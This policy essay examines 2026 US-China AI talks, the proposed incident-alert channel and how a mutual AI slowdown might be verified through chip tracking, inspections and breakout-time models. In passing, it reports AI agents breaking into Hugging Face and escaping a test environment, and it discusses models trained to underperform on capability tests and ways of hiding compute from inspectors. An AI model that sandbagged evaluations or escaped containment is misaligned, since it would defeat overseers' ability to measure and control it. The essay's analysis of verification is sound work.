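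The meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour and took place in the same week that Washington tightened its chip restrictions. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human.

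These are very different commitments. The first would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the others would allow almost any autonomous weapon as long as a person had ordered the campaign. None of them sets a minimum level of human involvement. An officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes is involved, but probably less than most people would hope.

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination to guard against AI's "safety risks" and keep AI under human control. The account doesn't mention military decisions. Xi's appeal is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is his own, not something both men are reported to have accepted. The understanding Bessent described covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker because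 both governments published the 2024 commitment.

A fuller version of the same report, Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), uses "security risks" where the other version uses "safety risks". Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. In American debates about AI, safety usually concerns accidents and misalignment, while security concerns attacks and theft. Negotiators could agree to share information about *anquan* and later discover that one side meant losing control of models and the other meant foreign hacking.

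BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a further agreement on "minimum guardrails". Xinhua's reports mention no such agreement, and the phrase may be a loose description of the point about military decisions. Trump also said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed how to define it.

| 2026 meeting | American account | Chinese account |
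|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI | The same, confirmed on 19 May |
| Washington, September | Dialogue, incident channel, next exchange by November, shared use of "super intelligence" | Dialogue, incident channel, next exchange in November |
| Shenzhen, November | Agreement to keep humans involved in major military actions, according to Bessent | Xi's call for coordination and human control, with no mention of military decisions |

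### Has the dialogue met, and who runs it?

China counts one meeting of the dialogue so far, in September. The White House appears to count it too, since it has promised a "next exchange". It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, a photo caption accompanying an article by Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as due that month. The governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation was enough, or held a session without publicity.

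Bessent is the most visible American official involved, and the September session took place within the trade talks. This helps because the trade negotiators know each other, meet often and have their presidents' attention. But holding the AI talks there also ties AI to tariffs and chips, so either side could suspend them to win concessions on other issues. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and American politics to test the détente.

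The Treasury also has little expertise in judging whether a model has escaped its developer's control. Other American agencies have some, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or negotiating with China about risk. Nor is it obvious which American office should take an urgent call from a Chinese official about a runaway model. China has a similar problem, because its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army are all involved.

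### What would trigger an alert?

Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Berkowitz had found it unclear in September which incidents would qualify.

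A Chinese negotiator said the two sides left specific questions for November because they had very little time before the September summit, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. The post argues that negotiators should first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. It also calls for more countries to have a voice.

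The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why the definition of a reportable incident matters. The break-in had no obvious Chinese victim, so Washington could have stayed silent if governments had to report only damage to the other country. If they had to report any model that escaped a test environment, Washington would have had to tell China about the break-in, along with many smaller failures that companies would rather keep private.

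Governments also can't pass on information they don't have. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days would be far too slow for a warning meant to prevent a misunderstanding. Open-weight models would create another problem, mostly for China. OpenAI can watch what happens on its own computers, but Moonshot can't see what a stranger does with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, so the victims of an incident might learn of it before Beijing does.

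### Could a warning prevent a crisis?

The best argument for the channel is that one government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate strike by the other. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns of this risk.

Suppose that American AI agents break into a Chinese port's network, and officials in Beijing think there is a 30% chance that it was an accident. If it was, Washington would send a warning 80% of the time. If it was a deliberate attack, Washington would send a false warning 20% of the time to cover its tracks. After a warning, Beijing should put the chance of an accident at:

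(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

If no warning comes, the chance falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why silence looks suspicious once a channel exists. A government that is slow to learn about its own companies' accidents could therefore be worse off than it was without the channel. A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything and includes details that help stop the intrusion.

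Earlier channels have had mixed results. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body that draws on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. China's defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Calls are most likely to go unanswered in the crises a hotline is meant for, so regular contact between the two sides' technical staff may be more useful than the hotline itself.

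### How much are these steps worth?

Some analysts consider the AI channel the most important result of the September summit, ahead of the tariff truce, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). Others told CBS News that the summit had produced no major breakthrough, but that its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so much for global competition that it is very difficult for them "to take aggressive action together".

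Commentators also disagree about what the two countries should attempt next. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes the dialogue will produce a crisis mechanism with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers this too ambitious and recommends frequent meetings between technical experts, without treating them as negotiations. The Tsinghua scholar similarly calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and favours exchanges on testing, exercises based on imagined incidents and work on shared terms. Abiri thinks the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

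The modest programme seems the better first step, partly because the two governments haven't yet shown that they can carry out even that. They do share some interests. A text hosted by Tsinghua University raises the concern that small groups could use AI to gain biological capabilities once confined to advanced state laboratories, which would threaten both countries whichever was ahead. Neither would lose much of its lead, or its chance of catching up, by telling the other how it tests for that danger.

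Tests before release would still miss a model that a company uses only internally, and Anthropic already has several such models. Incident reports would not show how many chips a company is using for AI research or how fast its next model is improving. The agreements so far therefore give neither country a reason to expect restraint from the other. Bessent praised the understanding on military decisions, but said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

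Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The most useful thing they could publish there is a list of the incidents each country must report, with a deadline and the name of an office that will answer.

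## Could a mutual slowdown be verified?

The United States and China could each check today that the other was keeping to a crude slowdown, by sending inspectors into each other's largest data centres and switching chips off. They cannot yet reliably check a finer slowdown, in which companies would train less but keep serving customers. The faster a country could gain something important by cheating, the better the checks must be.

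### What would an agreement limit?

The simplest limit to write down is one on training compute, but proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four, of which one would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. The lowest limit would have ruled out Kimi K2, and the highest would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Compliance would be hard to check because chips give no outward sign of what they are computing, and a company could split one run between several sites.

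A limit on capability is closer to what governments care about, but checking it requires testing unreleased models. A test can show that a model is over the limit only after the model exists. A company could also train its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, to bring out hidden ability, and by searching the company's research for signs of the deception.

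Automated AI research is the hardest activity to observe. An AI agent that improves a training method produces text and code, much like one that fixes a customer's software, and both may run on the same chips. Auditors would have to read the agents' work to tell them apart. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible checks on research, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared organisations or chips. A quota on research compute, like those proposed for American companies, would be easier to enforce.

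Most proposals therefore start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to check, partly because frontier AI cannot do without it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, break the task into four claims that an inspector must confirm:

1. Developers really did the work they declared.
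2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared chips did nothing else on a large scale.
4. No other large collections of chips exist.

A party that wants to cheat will look for the claim that is easiest to fake, so the verification system is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

### Counting the chips

Each country would first declare its chips and data centres. Inspectors would then follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, checking random samples on the way. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically possible now, because so few companies make advanced processors, fast memory and the machines that print circuits. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. But this analysis leaves out politics, and China would have to let Americans into the factories that make Huawei's chips.

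Chips bought before the agreement are harder to count. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further investigation. Smuggling makes the count harder still, because even an honest Chinese government might not know where every smuggled chip is, and owners who declared theirs would have to admit to buying them.

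A rival could also use a list of data centres to choose targets for an attack. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Looking for hidden data centres

A country can use satellites to look for undeclared sites without its rival's permission, but the images reveal nothing about the models inside. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of 2,000 square metres. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

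Electricity records could show a heavy load that stays constant day and night. But cryptocurrency miners and some factories have similar loads, the local power company would have to cooperate, and a site with its own generator might not appear in the records.

If a government disguised its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, nobody could rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. At the chip speed assumed earlier, hidden clusters would need roughly this long to break each limit:

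| Limit, in operations | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 10 months | 1 month |
| 10^27 | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A stricter limit on training compute covers more models, but developers can break it with smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Satellites could help a great deal in verifying a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which would hardly slow anyone down at present, but they would be almost useless for a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

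A government might also hide a data centre from satellites by putting it under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy such sites would be to detect. Baker and colleagues observe that only a few companies have built one, so a government that cheated this way would have to let more outsiders know about it.

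### Checking what the chips are doing

Even after inspectors locate the chips, they have to find out what the chips are running without learning how the models work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) lists this conflict between transparency and security among the main difficulties.

One option is for each chip to keep its own records. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, which could sign a record of every job. Another, confidential computing, could run an inspector's test on a company's model without revealing the model to the inspector or the test to the company. These features would give the clearest view of how chips are used while exposing the least confidential information, but researchers keep breaking them. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student with a laptop who defeated one of Intel's security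 modules. Each country would also have to trust features built into chips that the other had designed. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion.

Inspectors could instead attach devices to the chips that companies already have. Power meters might distinguish training from serving customers, because training tends to draw more power, in large synchronised peaks. A company could try to disguise one as the other, and nobody knows how reliably the meters would detect this. Network taps copy samples of the data that passes between chips. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* explains that the taps must intercept all or nearly all of the traffic to be effective. A tap could also be a spying device, so both countries would need to agree on a simple design and take randomly chosen taps apart.

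Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The company saves snapshots of the model as it trains, and declares the code and data that it used between them. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats them on separate computers, and checks that each one ends near the next snapshot. If the inspector repeats 1% of the intervals and the company has faked n of them, the chance of repeating at least one fake is:

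1 − 0.99^n

The chance of catching at least one fake is 63% if there are 100 and 95% if there are 300, so inspectors can learn a lot by repeating a small part of the declared work. But a company might be able to construct false snapshots that pass the test. Repeating declared work also can't detect undeclared work, so inspectors would want meters or taps as well.

The repeated runs could take place in a building that both countries secure. The inspecting country would supply and guard the computers, while the inspected one would control what left the building, perhaps only the word "pass" or "fail". IFP also describes an AI inspector that would read everything, give a minimal answer and then have its memory wiped, though the inspected company might try to trick it. None of these technologies is mature, and by IFP's optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide are working on them.

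### Inspectors, informants and spies

Resident inspectors could start much sooner. They can look for hidden rooms, check seals and cameras, and make sure nobody adds or removes chips. They cannot tell what a server is computing by looking at it, but they can confirm it is off without learning anything about the models. IFP therefore expects that a reliable agreement made today would need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns, and that pacing might in practice mean a pause. Inspectors would also see how a rival builds its data centres, some of which serve banks and government agencies as well as AI developers.

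Informants can expose cheating of any kind and require no new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with work on GPT-4 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. Some staff on a project that large might report a violation, and others might contradict each other in interviews. An agreement could restrict interview topics to protect commercial secrets. But a government could confine a violation to a few people it had vetted and was watching, and as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know what is going on.

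National intelligence agencies can monitor a rival without its permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from these agencies. But an agency may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its sources, so other governments have to take its word. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants American agencies to start tracking foreign compute now, because a deal might come before other verification technology is ready.

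### How long would cheating take?

Breakout time is how long a party that secretly breaks an agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. Suppose a country hides 5% of the compute it needs for a forbidden training run, a shortfall of a factor of 20. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the hidden chips will eventually be enough:

breakout time in years = ln(shortfall) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

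This gives ln 20 / ln 6 ≈ 1.67 years, or 20 months. If the country could also expand its hidden stock 2.5 times a year, about as fast as the world's supply of AI compute has been growing, it would need only 13 months. So tracking new chips would be worthwhile even if inspectors never found the old ones.

The sixfold gain comes from research that uses many chips, and a slowdown would stop much of that research. If efficiency only doubled each year, breakout would take more than four years. The country would also need chips for experiments before the training run and to use the model afterwards. But if it stole the weights of a finished model, it would not need the training run. Stretching a five-month run to ten months would let the country start nearly five months earlier, but it would finish at about the same time.

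The 5% in the example is a share of the compute for one forbidden run, not of China's total chips. China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, and 5% of those would be 100,000, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month. So an American official who hears that inspectors have found 95% of China's chips should not assume that a breakout would take 20 months.

### Plan A and a smaller first step

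The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for a mutual slowdown. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the two countries strike a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when models match top human experts, and resume in 2040. Until the pause, companies keep training and selling models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

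In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes how a slowdown could be verified. The US and Chinese governments would take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. The group behind the plan expects to find 98.5% of chips. It thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, and that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

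The breakout formula gives a less reassuring result. A project with 1.5% of the compute it needs is short by a factor of 67, and a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would close that gap in 28 months. The gap would last ten years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 50% a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because Plan A's estimate covers a whole research programme, not a single run, and such a programme would make slow progress with so few chips. But the programme could also learn from outside research, which would be transparent under Plan A. The plan is meant to limit this problem by relying more on extra compute than on better algorithms. Whether it would provide a decade of safety still depends heavily on how much a hidden project could learn from outside.

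IFP wants the US and Chinese governments to use their new AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing automated research, and to discuss which checks they would accept and whether a third party should carry them out. It does not ask either government to commit to a slowdown now. Under its plan, a US consortium of government and industry would build test hardware and then a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also proposes a contest in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team has cheated.

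Building prototypes looks like the best place to start. A cluster for this work might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is very little by the standards of frontier AI, and the results would be useful for almost any later agreement.

### The nuclear comparison

Governments that deeply distrusted each other have verified arms agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union relied largely on satellites to check the missile limits they agreed to in 1972. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side kept resident inspectors at a missile plant in the other's territory for 13 years. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on this history. In one of them, Mauricio Baker argues that AI agreements could become about as manageable to verify as nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips.

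The comparison with nuclear arms control has limits. Chips give off no radiation, and a thief can copy a model's weights but not a warhead. The largest difference is that the amount of uranium needed to build a bomb stays roughly constant, while the compute needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling. Inspections that are adequate in 2027 may be inadequate by 2029, even if the inspectors do everything right. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can hold back a particular capability indefinitely, and see it as a way to gain time for building defences.

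The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed around breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb, which it lengthened from two or three months to about a year. The United States left in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. Good checks were not enough to preserve either agreement. Without checks, however, a country can cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a hidden biological weapons programme despite a treaty banning such weapons.

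The terms of an agreement matter as much as the inspections. According to Hatz, one study found that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American offer to give up atomic bombs because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could raise the same objection to an AI freeze that left the United States permanently ahead. Plan A avoids this objection by giving both countries the same ceiling, but the United States would then have to give up its lead.

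### Would cheating pay?

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain that both sides would have reason to keep. Both governments may fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects sites linked to the military and who gets the economic gains. A LessWrong post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, criticizes the plan for explaining how to make compute visible but not how the two governments would make decisions. Cheating is also most tempting when the other side complies, because a small hidden project can overtake a rival that has paused development.

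Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this temptation. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep a pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't find out in time. If the other does find out in time, both race. With a chance p of getting caught in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

The chance of getting caught therefore needs to be only about 32%. This is the best reply to critics who demand near-perfect checks. But it assumes that both governments weigh the odds this way, and a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time.

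Weak checks can be enough when breakout is slow, because inspectors have more chances to notice cheating. In Gan's example, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to overtake a paused leader, since it gradually runs out of things to copy. Inspectors with about a 3% chance of discovering the cheating each month would have a 32% chance of discovering it over 12 months, but only 17% over six. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no affordable amount of checking would then deter it. The American advantage in chips may therefore make an agreement easier to sustain.

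Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. More checking can make up for this at first, but after 18.9 months the checking costs the countries more than they gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of checking would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. Plan A's five-year pause would need much cheaper checks or limits on making new chips.

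Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is a decisive victory. If victory instead meant being first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, a cheating follower would still lose in Gan's example, because the leader would restart after the planned three years and build such AI first.

A first pause should probably last less than a year, with an option to renew. In Gan's example, the pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up, even if the cheating went undetected. That would reassure Washington more than Beijing, because a leader that cheats is already ahead.
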